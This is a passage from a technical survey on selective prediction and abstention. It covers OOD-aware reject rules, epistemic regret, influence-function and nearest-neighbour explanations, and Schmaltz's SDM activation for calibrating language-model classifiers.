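If the aim is only to minimise cost, separate cut-offs are not quite optimal. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) shows that the best rule adds the two signals together. Let $r(x)$ be the probability of an error if the input is in-distribution, and let $g(x)$ be how many times more probable the input is under the OOD distribution. Suppose a share $\pi$ of inputs are OOD, any wrong answer costs 1, and abstaining costs $c$ for in-distribution inputs and nothing for the others. The system should then answer when

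$$r(x) + \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\, g(x) \le c$$

With $\pi = 0.05$ and $c = 0.3$, an input with an error probability of 0.05 is worth answering if $g(x)$ is at most 4.75. At an error probability of 0.25, the limit falls to 0.95. *SCOD* (2024) proves that nobody can learn such a rule from in-distribution data alone without further assumptions, so a distance is only a guess at $g$.

In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) measured how much a second threshold helps on a mixture of familiar and OOD images. They counted every accepted OOD image as an error. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, adding the neighbour score to softmax confidence lowered the area under the risk-coverage curve from 0.202 to 0.197 with near-OOD images, and from 0.368 to 0.335 with far-OOD images. These figures use the thresholds that work best on the test images themselves, so adding a second score could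 not have made the results worse.

In a more realistic test, the researchers paired confidence with ReAct, a detector not based on distance. They chose both thresholds using CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, then tested them on handwritten digits. They used the F1 score, which is high when most accepted answers are right and the system answers most familiar inputs correctly. Using both thresholds scored 26.0 out of 100, compared with 24.4 for confidence alone. The best thresholds for the digits would have scored 31.9. Most of that possible gain was lost because the thresholds had been chosen on a different kind of unfamiliar image.

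### Abstaining for lack of data

Some ambiguous inputs would defeat even a perfectly informed classifier. Franc and Paplham (2025), in *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction*, propose abstaining only when the system's shortage of data makes its prediction worse. They measure this by the regret, the expected extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the true distribution:

$$E(x, D) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\, y}\bigl[\ell(y, H(x, D)) - \ell(y, h(x, \theta))\bigr]$$

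Here $\ell$ is the loss, $H(x, D)$ is the prediction learned from the training data $D$, and $h(x, \theta)$ is the best prediction given the true parameters $\theta$. The average is over the parameters that remain plausible given the data. The system abstains when the regret exceeds a chosen penalty for abstaining. Franc and Paplham prove that this rule minimises the expected regret plus that penalty. The total expected loss is the regret plus an aleatoric part, which is the loss that remains even when $\theta$ is known.

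Suppose an error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a loss of 0.3. For a scrawled digit, every plausible model gives even odds of a 4 or a 9. The expected loss is 0.5, but the informed predictor would do no better, so the regret is 0 and the system answers. For an old-fashioned numeral missing from the training data, half the models assign probability 1 to a 4 and the other half to a 9. The expected loss is still 0.5, but the informed predictor would make no errors, so the regret is 0.5 and the system abstains. Chow's rule would reject both inputs because their expected loss exceeds 0.3. Regret is therefore useful for finding where more data would help, but it protects poorly against wrong answers. It is also undefined for an image of a shoe, which has no correct digit.

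In linear regression with constant noise and no prior preference among lines, the regret under squared loss equals the noise variance times the leverage. The old warning limit on leverage is then also a limit on regret, if the true relationship is a straight line. Franc and Paplham tested their rule on simulated cubic curves, for which they could compute everything exactly. The rule gave the lowest regret over all levels of coverage at every training-set size. With little data, a rule based on total uncertainty did almost as well, because most of the uncertainty was epistemic.

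On real data, calculating regret requires an estimate of the true label probabilities. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) estimated these from datasets in which several people had labelled each image, including about 50 labels for every CIFAR-10 test image. It compared 14 methods, including SNGP and DDU. On CIFAR-10, the methods' ranking by how well they identified regret correlated only weakly with their ranking on OOD detection (rank correlation 0.18 for near-OOD and 0.04 for far-OOD). It correlated strongly with their ranking on ordinary selective prediction (0.96), because the images with the highest risk were mostly also those with the highest regret. On one set of tree photographs, where most of the risk came from disagreement among labellers, the correlation with selective prediction fell to 0.25.

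Paplhám and colleagues also prove that a system with limits on both risk and regret should threshold a weighted sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts, with at least as much weight on the epistemic part. So a high AUROC for OOD detection is weak evidence that a score finds the inputs where the classifier falls furthest short of the best possible prediction. Their measure of regret also includes errors caused by the network's design and training, which more data might not fix.

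## Explaining a prediction by training examples

A person deciding a referred case needs more than a distance or a p-value. A nearest-neighbour score can also supply the training examples behind the number, which may reveal a wrong label, an odd match or a lack of similar cases. Sometimes the examples help even when the distance does not. In the experiment by Li, Lu and colleagues, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats, so no distance could flag the dogs. But someone who saw a dog next to its nearest training images, presumably cats, would notice the error at once.

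In 1999 Rich Caruana and colleagues proposed explaining a neural network's predictions with training examples. They treated the activity of the network's hidden units as a list of features and looked up the training case with the most similar activity.

Papernot and Frosst give the example of a doctor checking a system's diagnosis. Seeing the past records closest to the new patient's could help the doctor avoid both trusting the system blindly and ignoring it. If there are no close records, the hospital knows which cases to collect and label. Neighbours can also show that the features are poor. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) suggests looking at the neighbours of misclassified validation examples for clues to a better feature space or distance.

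### Similarity and influence

A neighbour search finds training examples that resemble the input, but it does not show that they caused the prediction. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) ranks training data by similarity in the model's own representation, and states that this does not show influence. Showing influence would require estimating how the model would have turned out with different training data.

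Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate how much the loss on a test input would change if one training example were missing. Retraining the network once for every example would take far too long, so they use an approximation from statistics:

$$L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta_{-z}) - L(z_{\text{test}}, \hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\, \nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

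Here $\hat\theta$ and $\hat\theta_{-z}$ are the weights after training with and without the example $z$, and $n$ is the number of training examples. Each gradient $\nabla L$ shows how the loss on one example changes with the weights. The Hessian matrix $H$ describes how sharply the average training loss curves. The sharper the curve, the less the weights move when $z$ is removed. A positive result means that $z$ helped the prediction.

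Suppose a model has a single weight, equal to the average of its training values 1, 2 and 6, which is 3. With half the squared error as the loss, $H$ is 1, and the approximation predicts that removing the 6 will change the weight by (3 − 6)/3 = −1. The true change is −1.5, since the average of 1 and 2 is 1.5. With 1,000 training values, the estimate would be off by only 0.1%.

The formula's assumptions don't hold for neural networks, but it can still work. Koh and Liang removed the 100 most influential examples, one at a time, from the training set of a small digit classifier, and continued training from the existing weights after each removal. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86, though continuing training is an easier test than retraining from scratch.

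Influence differs from similarity because it depends on the training example's label and on how well the network fits that example. An example with almost no loss has almost no influence, however close it is to the input. Koh and Liang trained the last layer of an image network to tell dogs from fish. Some of the training images that most helped it recognise a particular fish were of dogs whose features were very different from the fish's. In a task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, some training 7s made the classifier less likely to recognise another 7. A search for similar examples with the same label would have missed the dogs and might have presented the harmful 7s as support. For a classifier based directly on pixel distance, however, nearby fish were mostly helpful and nearby dogs mostly harmful, so similarity was a reasonable guide to influence.

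Influence can also trace an error to gaps in the data. Koh and Liang used records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would be readmitted to hospital. The data included 24 children, 3 of whom had been readmitted. They removed the records of 20 children who had not been readmitted, so that 3 of the remaining 4 had been, and the model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these errors, the four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. Inspecting the model's coefficients would not have singled out the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the feature marking children.

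*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) shows that similarity measures the effect of a hypothetical training step. Suppose a score for the input $q$ is $w^\top\phi(q)$, where $\phi(q)$ is its feature vector. One extra training step that raises the same score for an example $x$ adds a multiple of $\phi(x)$ to $w$, so the score for $q$ changes in proportion to $\phi(x)^\top\phi(q)$, the similarity of the two. This step ignores the label of $x$, and the actual training may have included no step like it.

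### Predictions made by a weighted vote

In some models, the training examples determine the prediction directly. Card, Zhang and Smith (2019), in *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, replace the softmax with a vote by all the training examples, in which closer examples have more weight:

$$P(y = k \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i = k} e^{-\lVert h - h_i \rVert^2}}{\sum_{i} e^{-\lVert h - h_i \rVert^2}}$$

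Here $h$ is the network's output for the input and $h_i$ its output for training example $i$. Suppose there are three training examples, at distances of 0.5 (class A), 1 (class B) and 2 (class A). Their weights are 0.779, 0.368 and 0.018. Class A gets 68% of the total weight, and the nearest example alone supplies 67%.

On eight of nine datasets of images, text and tables, accuracy was indistinguishable from that of a softmax network of the same size. On the ninth, a dataset of forest cover types, accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 77.4% for the softmax network. Each pass through the training data took about 50% longer.

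The vote is an exact explanation of only the last step of the prediction. In the example, deleting the nearest neighbour from the vote would reduce class A's share to 5%. Retraining without that neighbour might have a different effect, because the neighbour also helped shape the features. The weights also don't explain why the network placed two examples close together.

A complete explanation can be very long, since most predictions depend on a large share of the training set. Card and colleagues tested whether a short list of examples would be enough. The ten nearest examples alone gave the same label as the full vote for 98% of CIFAR-10 images, but for only 85% of programming questions and 77% of the forest-cover data.

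The nearest training examples and their weights can help explain a prediction. For a question about the software Drupal, the three nearest training questions were also about Drupal and had weights of 0.994. For "save data from editable division", whose correct label was Ajax, the nearest questions were labelled Matlab, Apache and Excel and had weights of only 0.21, 0.13 and 0.13. Another model predicted that a 30-year-old cleaner earned more than $50,000 a year. Her five nearest neighbours all had different occupations from hers but the same recorded capital gain, 99,999, which suggests that the prediction was based on capital gain.

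A class can receive a large share of the vote even when the input has no close neighbours. In the three-example case, adding 10 to each distance raises class A's share from 68% to 99.998%, but its total weight before division falls from 0.80 to about $10^{-48}$. Card and colleagues therefore use the undivided total to compute a credibility score like the one in Deep k-Nearest Neighbors. When they left one type of forest out of training, its examples had an average credibility of 0.2 by this measure, compared with 0.9 for a softmax network.

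### Looking for bias and matching parts of a text

Besides finding mislabelled digits, Papernot and McDaniel used neighbours to investigate a possible bias. An ImageNet classifier had labelled a photograph of Barack Obama throwing an American football as "basketball", and an earlier study had linked such errors to skin colour. The ten nearest training images in the basketball class showed seven black players and three white ones. Many also showed a ball in the air, similar in colour to the football. When the researchers cropped out the football, the prediction changed to "racket". The new neighbours all showed white tennis players, mostly dressed in white, on green lawns.

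The neighbours shared several features with the photograph, including the background, the clothing and the raised arm, so they could not show on their own which feature mattered. The crop is better evidence that the ball mattered, because changing the input changed the prediction. Papernot and McDaniel acknowledge that the crop does not rule out an effect of skin colour as well.

For a long text, a similar phrase may be more helpful than a similar document. In *Detecting Local Insights from Global Labels*, Schmaltz (2019) matches individual words in context, a method called exemplar auditing. The last part of the network consists of filters that respond to short runs of words. The classifier uses only each filter's strongest response in the text, so that response can be credited to the words that produced it. If a filter's strongest response is 2 and its weight for the class "contains a grammatical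 error" is 1.5, each of those words receives 3 points towards "error". A network trained only with labels for whole sentences can therefore mark individual words as likely errors. The method also uses the filter responses to represent each marked word as a vector, and finds the words in the training data with the closest vectors.

Users can add sentences or corrected labels to the database without retraining the network. In Schmaltz's tests, this could reduce false alarms on correct sentences from unfamiliar sources. Schmaltz cautions that the approach does not explain the model in a formal sense and describes the matches as a tool for analysing the model and its data. (The SDM activation, covered in the next section, also matches inputs to training examples.)

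### Testing the explanations

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) sets three minimum requirements for a method that picks the most relevant training example. First, its ranking of the examples should change when a randomly initialised network replaces the trained one; otherwise the explanation doesn't depend on what the network learned. Second, the chosen example should belong to the predicted class. Third, when the original classes are merged at random into two large ones and a network is trained on those, the chosen example should still come from the same original class as the input.

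The table gives average success rates across image, text and tabular data. Gradient cosine compares the directions of two examples' loss gradients. Relative influence does the same after adjusting for the Hessian.

| Method | Randomization test | Same class | Same original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Distance between last-layer features | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
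| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence | Passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradient cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Hanawa and colleagues recommend gradient cosine. Of the three estimators that *Under the Influence* (2026) compares, it needs by far the least computation and is the only one that does not correct for curvature. Influence functions did badly because a few training examples with very large gradients ranked highest for inputs of every class. For example, multiplying gradient length by cosine gives a score of 5 to a training example with length 100 and cosine 0.05, but only 1.8 to one with length 2 and cosine 0.9.

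Both class tests measure whether an explanation looks sensible, not whether it is true. They would count the dog images that helped Koh and Liang's network recognise a fish as failures. Gradient cosine also has a built-in advantage on these tests. In a linear classifier with two classes, the part of the gradient that depends on the label points in opposite directions for the two classes, so examples from the other class get a negative score whenever the inputs are similar. Because the test requires an example from the predicted class even when the prediction is wrong, a method that scores 0.996 will almost always find a supporting example for a mistake.

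Retraining is a more direct test of influence. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes two versions. One removes the examples named in the explanation, retrains the model and measures how much the loss on the input changes. The other keeps those examples, randomly flips the labels of the others and retrains the model, in which case the prediction should stay the same if the explanation is complete.

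Removing examples one at a time can miss their joint effect. If two training images are nearly identical, removing just one may barely change the prediction, even when removing both would change it a lot. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) retrained small models from scratch without whole groups of examples and measured the change in average test loss. Adding up individual influences sometimes predicted this change poorly. An estimate that included interactions between examples had a higher correlation with the measured change in every setting, by up to 0.67.

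Retraining large language models this way would take a lot of computation, so researchers also use indirect checks. *Select or Project?* (2026) paraphrases each training text and tests whether a gradient-based method ranks the original first. Since a paraphrase should change the model in much the same way as the original, a method that fails cannot be trusted to rank influence. Passing is weaker evidence, because a simple search for shared words might pass too.

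### Do the examples help people?

*Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham and Nugent, 2009) noted that showing only the nearest neighbour has shortcomings, partly because people may not see why the case is relevant. *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) found that examples helped people judge whether ambiguous ImageNet classifications were correct, but only when the relevant parts of the images were highlighted.

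Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, asked 98 people to judge a classifier of handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they did not know. Half of the 36 predictions were wrong. One group saw three ordinary nearest neighbours from the predicted class, while the other saw three images chosen because they resembled a typical member of that class in the regions that mattered most to the classifier.

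People who saw the typical examples judged 70% of the predictions correctly and took 12.9 seconds per image, compared with 65% and 15.7 seconds for people who saw ordinary neighbours. The difference came mainly from the classifier's errors. On a five-point scale of correctness, people gave wrong predictions an average rating of 2.49 with typical examples and 2.83 with ordinary neighbours. Both groups rated correct predictions at about 4.3. Trust in the system did not differ significantly between the groups.

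A close neighbour can therefore falsely reassure people. If the classifier mistakes an oddly written digit for a 4, the nearest training 4s are likely to be odd in the same way, so the match looks convincing. A typical 4 makes the mismatch easier to see. But Ford and Keane's formula ranks candidates by their resemblance to the typical class member rather than the image in question, so the examples that helped people more may be less informative about how the network reached its answer. The study also had no group without examples, so it does not show whether ordinary neighbours were better than none.

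### Showing people's data

This kind of explanation suits medical records, but they are private. *Exemplar Auditing for Multi-Label Biomedical Text Classification* (2020) matches clinical notes to training notes by diagnosis. For a urinary tract infection, one of its matches is a fragment of another patient's record that mentions a heart-rhythm disorder, delirium and two antibiotics. The fragment contains no name, but someone who knew the patient might recognise them from this combination.

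Card and colleagues suggest their method mainly for settings where users are allowed to inspect the training data, such as social science research or medical image analysis. If users are not allowed to see the data, the system can show only the neighbours' weights and labels. Users can then see how unusual a case is, but not how it resembles earlier ones.

Even this can leak information. Someone who knows everything in a person's record except the diagnosis could enter those details as a query. If that record was in the training data, it would appear as a neighbour at distance zero, with a weight of 1, and its label could reveal the diagnosis.

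## Combining similarity, distance and decision margin: the SDM activation

The nearest training examples can help set a classifier's confidence as well as explain its predictions. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* (Schmaltz, 2026) replaces the softmax with a function that also uses the distance to the nearest training example and how many of the nearest examples support the prediction. Schmaltz, who also developed exemplar auditing, released the first version in 2025. The SDM method includes a rule for abstaining, and users can inspect the training examples behind each score.

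### Three signals in one formula

The magnitude signal consists of the logits $z$.

The similarity signal, $q$, counts the nearest training examples that support the prediction. An example supports the prediction if it belongs to the predicted class and the network classifies it correctly. The count starts with the closest example, moves outwards and stops at the first one that fails, so $q$ is 0 if the closest example fails, even if the next thousand would have passed.

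The distance signal, $d$, is the share of calibration examples that are farther from their nearest training example than the input is from its nearest one. If the input's nearest training example is 3 units away, and 500 of 1,000 calibration examples are more than 3 units from theirs, $d$ is 0.5. It is 1 if the input's features exactly match those of a training example, and 0 if the input is farther away than every calibration example. $d$ is almost the same as a conformal p-value for nearest-neighbour distance, although Schmaltz ranks the distance within each class.

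The SDM activation changes the base of the softmax from $e$ to $2 + q$ and multiplies the logits by $d$:

$$\mathrm{SDM}(z)_k = \frac{(2+q)^{\,d\,z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} (2+q)^{\,d\,z_j}}$$

With logits of 2 and 0, softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.881. SDM gives different answers depending on $q$ and $d$:

| $q$ | $d$ | Probability of the first class |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 0.5 | 0.990 |
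| 98 | 0.1 | 0.715 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.800 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| any | 0 | 0.500 |

The formula is equivalent to giving each input its own softmax temperature, $1/(d \ln(2+q))$. With $d = 0.5$, the temperature is about 2.9 when $q = 0$ and 0.43 when $q = 98$. SDM doesn't change the predicted class, but it can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence.

When $d$ is 0, every class gets the same probability however large the logits are, as Liu and colleagues recommend for inputs far from the training data. When $d$ is small but not 0, large logits can still produce high confidence. With logits of 20 and 0, $q = 98$ and $d = 0.1$, the confidence is 0.9999, even though 90% of calibration examples are closer to the training data than this input.

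SDM can also make some errors worse. If a dog has the same features as the cats in the training data, its nearest neighbours are probably correctly classified cats. With $q = 98$ and $d = 0.5$, SDM would raise the confidence in "cat" from 0.881 to 0.990. A single mislabelled training example can also lower the confidence by reducing $q$ to 0 if it is the nearest neighbour.

### Training the adaptor

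Schmaltz adds SDM to a language model without changing the model's own weights. For each text, he concatenates the model's final-layer vector at the last position with the average of its final-layer vectors over all positions. This gives 6,144 numbers for Phi-3.5-mini and 8,192 for Mixtral 8x7B. A small trainable network, the adaptor, turns these numbers into 1,000 features. SDM uses these features to measure distances between texts, and a last layer turns them into logits. The added layers have about 6 million parameters for Phi-3.5-mini, which itself has 3.8 billion, and about 8 million for Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion.

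Because $q$ and $d$ depend on the features, they change as the adaptor learns. Gradient descent cannot easily pass through a neighbour search, so the training procedure holds $q$ and $d$ fixed while it adjusts the weights, then calculates them again from the new features. The loss for a training example with correct label $y$ is

$$-\log_{2+q}\, \mathrm{SDM}(z)_y$$

Changing the base of the logarithm has a useful effect. The derivative of this loss with respect to logit $z_k$ is

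$$d\,\bigl(\mathrm{SDM}(z)_k - \mathbf{1}[k = y]\bigr)$$

An isolated training example with $d = 0.1$ therefore has a direct effect on the logits one-tenth as large as that of an example with $d = 1$ and the same probabilities. An example with $d = 0$ has no direct effect. This limits how much the adaptor can change to fit outliers.

Schmaltz trained the model ten times, each time with different starting weights and a different split of the labelled data into training and calibration sets, and kept one. When he searched for neighbours using the language model's original features instead of the adaptor's, the system still met its accuracy target but answered fewer inputs on most datasets.

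### The high-reliability region

Schmaltz proposes a stricter rule than answering whenever the SDM probability is at least 0.95. The rule aims for 95% accuracy on the answered inputs of each class separately, because overall accuracy can hide a large difference between classes.

The rule first combines the three signals into one number:

$$q' = \min\bigl(q,\; (2+q)^{\mathrm{SDM}(z)_{\hat y}}\bigr)$$

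where $\hat y$ is the predicted class. With $q = 98$ and an SDM probability of 0.990, $q'$ is about 95.5. If the probability is only 0.6, $q'$ falls to 15.8. If $q$ is 0, so is $q'$, and the system always abstains.

A search then looks for a minimum value of $q'$ among the calibration examples. Suppose it is testing a minimum of 50 for a classifier of true and false statements. It keeps the calibration examples with $q'$ of at least 50 and, for each class, finds the SDM probability of the correct label that 95% of its remaining examples reach. If this is 0.97 for the false statements but 0.91 for the true ones, the test fails because both numbers must be at least 0.95. The search then tries higher minimums. If the numbers at a minimum of 80 are 0.98 and 0.96, it stops there and uses them as the probability thresholds for predicting "false" and "true".

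The system answers a new input only if its $q'$ is at least 80 and the probability of the predicted class reaches that class's threshold. Schmaltz calls the inputs that pass both tests the high-reliability region. In each class, at least 95% of the calibration examples with a high enough $q'$ reach their own class's threshold. Two classes cannot both have a probability above one half, so these examples all receive the correct label. The rest are either errors or abstentions, so accuracy on the answered examples of each class is at least 95%.

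With two classes, thresholds just above 0.5 would be enough for this argument, so requiring 0.95 makes the system more cautious than it needs to be to meet the accuracy target. However, the search tries many minimum values on the same labelled examples and, unlike Geifman and El-Yaniv's method, does not correct for this. Its 95% is therefore an estimate, not a bound that holds with a stated probability.

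Schmaltz offers a partial remedy for small samples, which lowers $d$ by

$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2\hat n}\ln\frac{2}{1-\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the target accuracy and $\hat n$ is an estimate of how many calibration examples are relevant to the input. With $\hat n = 100$ and a 95% target, $\epsilon$ is 0.136. In the example with $q = 98$, $d$ would fall from 0.5 to 0.364 and the confidence from 0.990 to 0.966. The estimate of $\hat n$ rests on an assumption that inputs with a higher $q'$ have more relevant data behind them. Schmaltz recommends this correction for applications but leaves it out of the main experiments.

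### Results on reviews, posts and factual statements

Schmaltz tested the method on two tasks with yes-or-no answers. In the first, the system learned to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The shifted test used 4,750 short social media posts on other topics, half of them positive, but the prompt still described each post as a film review. In the second task, the system learned from simple true or false statements that researchers had produced largely from templates. The test used 245 statements that a language model had written and people had checked.

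The target accuracy was 95% for every method. The table gives the accuracy on answered inputs for Mixtral, with coverage in brackets. The second row shows an ordinary adaptor of the same design, trained on the same task with softmax. The Bayesian last layer is similar to the one Kristiadi and colleagues used.

| Rule for answering | Film reviews | Social media posts | Factual statements |
|---|---|---|---|
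| Mixtral's own softmax ≥ 0.95 | 93% (100%) | 68% (99%) | 73% (100%) |
| Ordinary adaptor, softmax ≥ 0.95 | 99% (87%) | 87% (10%) | 89% (42%) |
| Bayesian last layer ≥ 0.95 | 99% (87%) | 96% (12%) | 94% (35%) |
| SDM probability ≥ 0.95 | 98% (90%) | 97% (8%) | 93% (27%) |
| SDM high-reliability region | 99% (74%) | 95% (2%) | no answers |

On the posts, Mixtral's own softmax produced an answer in almost every case, but only 68% of those answers were correct. It labelled almost all the negative posts correctly but only 35% of the positive ones. About 2% of the posts fell in the high-reliability region, where accuracy was 95%.

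The ordinary adaptor is a fairer comparison, because it also learned from task data. It answered 10% of the posts with 87% accuracy, while a simple threshold on the SDM probability answered 8% with 97% accuracy. This is good evidence that SDM improved on softmax, since the coverage was similar. Some of the improvement came from better predictions, because even without abstention, the network trained with SDM labelled 77% of the posts correctly, compared with 70% for the ordinary adaptor. For Phi, the difference was larger, at 88% against 59%.

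For Mixtral, the Bayesian last layer answered slightly more posts than the SDM threshold with almost the same accuracy. On the factual statements, it answered more and was more accurate. But only 79% of the posts it labelled negative were actually negative, whereas the SDM threshold was at least 96% accurate for each true class and each predicted class. The Bayesian layer's results were also less consistent across models. One Bayesian version for Phi answered 44% of the posts with only 68% accuracy, while Phi's high-reliability region contained about 1% of the posts and had no errors.

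The similarity signal $q$ made SDM abstain much less often on familiar inputs. When Schmaltz used only $d$ to adjust an ordinary softmax, Phi answered 54% of the film reviews. With $q$ included, it answered 81%, and accuracy was 99% in both cases.

### The cost of abstaining

On the film reviews, the SDM networks for both models were 96% accurate without abstaining, which already met the target. Restricting answers to the high-reliability region raised accuracy to 99% but left 26% of reviews unanswered for Mixtral and 32% for Phi. That trade-off may be worthwhile in some applications, but the target didn't require it. Using the SDM threshold alone left only 10% and 19% unanswered.

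The result for Mixtral on the factual statements was empty because the search had found no suitable minimum on the calibration set. The system would have rejected any input, familiar or not, so the empty result is not evidence that it can detect unfamiliar data. On the calibration set, the simple SDM threshold accepted 73% of statements, with at least 95% accuracy for each class. Lowering the target from 95% to 94% let the search succeed, and the resulting region covered 46% of the calibration set and 19% of the test statements. Accuracy on those test statements was 96%, though only 80% of the few "false" labels were correct.

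Schmaltz regards a failed search as a useful signal that the data or the model cannot support the target. A failed search prevents someone from deploying a system based on unsupported confidence scores. But because changing the target by one percentage point changed the result so much, an engineer should check several targets before concluding that the model is inadequate.

The minimum $q'$ was 52 for Phi and 63 for Mixtral on the reviews, and 95 for Phi on the factual statements. Since $q'$ cannot exceed $q$, an input needs at least that many supporting neighbours in a row. An input from a class with only 40 training examples could therefore never qualify in these systems, even if the network recognised the class perfectly.

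Schmaltz also shuffled the words of the film reviews. Many were still easy to classify, because words such as "terrible" reveal the opinion in any order. With its ordinary adaptor, Phi answered 25% of the shuffled reviews with 97% accuracy, but when restricted to the high-reliability region it answered fewer than 1%. Schmaltz counts this as successful detection of unfamiliar inputs, but someone who only wanted correct answers would have preferred the ordinary adaptor. Abstaining was more helpful on shuffled factual statements, which all counted as false. Phi answered 24% of them with only 20% accuracy using the ordinary adaptor, and none when restricted to the high-reliability region.

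### Which shifts the region can handle

Guarantees from calibration data generally weaken under distribution shift, but Schmaltz argues that the high-reliability region can withstand some kinds of shift. If most inputs suddenly lie beyond every calibration distance, the system rejects them because $d$ is 0, and its accuracy on the remaining inputs does not change. A softmax threshold does not protect against this kind of shift.

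The separate thresholds also help if one class becomes more common while the inputs within each class stay the same. If the system is 95% accurate on the answered inputs of each class, its overall accuracy stays at 95% for any mixture of the classes. But its predictions of a rare class can still become unreliable. Suppose it answers 1,000 statements, 990 true and 10 false. It may label about 50 of the true statements "false", along with 9 or 10 of the false ones, so a "false" label would be right only about one time in six.

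The argument does not cover unfamiliar inputs that fall inside the region, such as dogs with the features of cats. Schmaltz acknowledges that no method can stay calibrated under every possible shift.

### Using and updating the examples

For each answer, a user can look at the training texts that contributed to $q$ and at calibration examples from the same part of the region. These examples directly affect the confidence score, although the predicted class comes from the logits. The system therefore has to keep the training features and search them for each input. Schmaltz compares this overhead to that of looking up documents for a language model.

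An engineer can also add labelled examples to the database without retraining. This changes $q$ and $d$, and therefore the confidence, but not the predicted class. The examples can even come from outside the known classes. If someone adds pictures of shoes to a digit classifier's database, a new shoe will probably have one of them as its nearest neighbour. The classifier can never predict "shoe", so the neighbour's label cannot match the prediction, $q$ is 0 and the system abstains. Schmaltz suggests this as a simpler alternative to training an extra "none of these" class, but has not yet compared the two. Like such a class, it would work only for inputs that resemble the added examples.

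### How far the evidence goes

The shifted tests involved few answers. If the model answered about 95 posts in the high-reliability region and made 5 errors, the binomial bound from Geifman and El-Yaniv's method would allow an error rate of up to about 11%. Phi answered about 29 factual statements in its high-reliability region, all correctly, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 10%. All 29 were true, so the test does not measure Phi's accuracy on false statements in that region.

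The published results also lack error bars. In his *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026), a form that accompanies the paper, Schmaltz answers a question about error bars by citing his accuracy measures and his method for estimating sample sizes. Neither shows how much the results would vary if the whole experiment were repeated. The main tests cover only two tasks with two classes each, though the accompanying code includes a test on news articles in four categories.

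A more important gap is that Schmaltz compared SDM with softmax thresholds, temperature scaling, conformal prediction sets and Bayesian last layers, but not with a Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour score. The tests therefore do not show whether SDM is better than two separate thresholds, one on softmax confidence and one on distance. Most of the comparisons also use a single threshold of 0.95. Risk-coverage curves would show whether softmax could match SDM's accuracy if it accepted equally few inputs.

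Schmaltz, the paper's only author, also founded Reexpress AI, a company whose work centres on SDM. An early form of the idea appeared in *Reexpress*, a 2024 demonstration of data-analysis software. In the abstract of the first 2025 paper, Schmaltz wrote that the method would "solve" the problem of neural network robustness, and he changed this to "address" in a later version. In the July 2026 paper, he claims more modestly that SDM is more robust than existing softmax-based calibration methods, and the results support this for these tasks. That paper also uses a simpler rule for abstaining than the earlier one, so results from the two versions are not interchangeable. All the results described above come from Schmaltz's own experiments. His code is public, and an independent test against other distance methods would be the most useful next step.

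In *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Language Models*, Schmaltz (2025) tried to reduce the number of abstentions by changing the language model itself. An SDM layer classifies whether the model's response follows its instructions, and the layer's $q$ values set the base of the loss while the model learns to predict the next word. During training, the model also generates bad responses that are hard to tell from good ones, and the system learns from these too. The resulting models abstained less often than strong models fine-tuned by standard methods.

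## Distance scores for text generated by language models

In Schmaltz's main tests, a language model chose between two labels, but people mostly use these models to write free text, such as a summary or an answer to a question. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a feature vector, turns it into a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and picks the next token from the resulting probabilities.

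A 50-token answer has 50 feature vectors at every layer, and a distance score has to combine them. There is also no short list of classes to measure distances to. The vocabulary may contain more than 100,000 tokens, and none of them represents correct or incorrect answers in general, since "Chicago" can be right for one question and wrong for another.

### The missing reference set

An image classifier's training images can serve as reference data, but a language model's pretraining data are harder to use because they may run to trillions of tokens and the developer often keeps them secret. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) also notes that a model may do badly on some of the tasks in its own pretraining data, so closeness to those data would not guarantee a good answer.

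In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) counted how often short token sequences from each question and answer occurred in the full pretraining corpus of the RedPajama models, which is public and contains 1.3 trillion tokens. On general-knowledge questions, the question's counts predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The probability the model assigned to its own answer was a better predictor. Adding the counts and the probability of the question raised the best accuracy at detecting false answers from 64% to 73% on one dataset, but only from 77.6% to 78.1% on another. Matching exact wording is a crude measure of familiarity, so a distance based on meaning might do better.

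Most researchers use a smaller reference set, such as the data used to fine-tune the model for one task, or a collection of answers labelled true or false. (The SDM activation also relies on labelled texts.)

### Summaries and translations

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, fine-tuned a summarization model on BBC news articles, then gave it other kinds of text. For some CNN articles, the model's entire summary was "All images are copyrighted".

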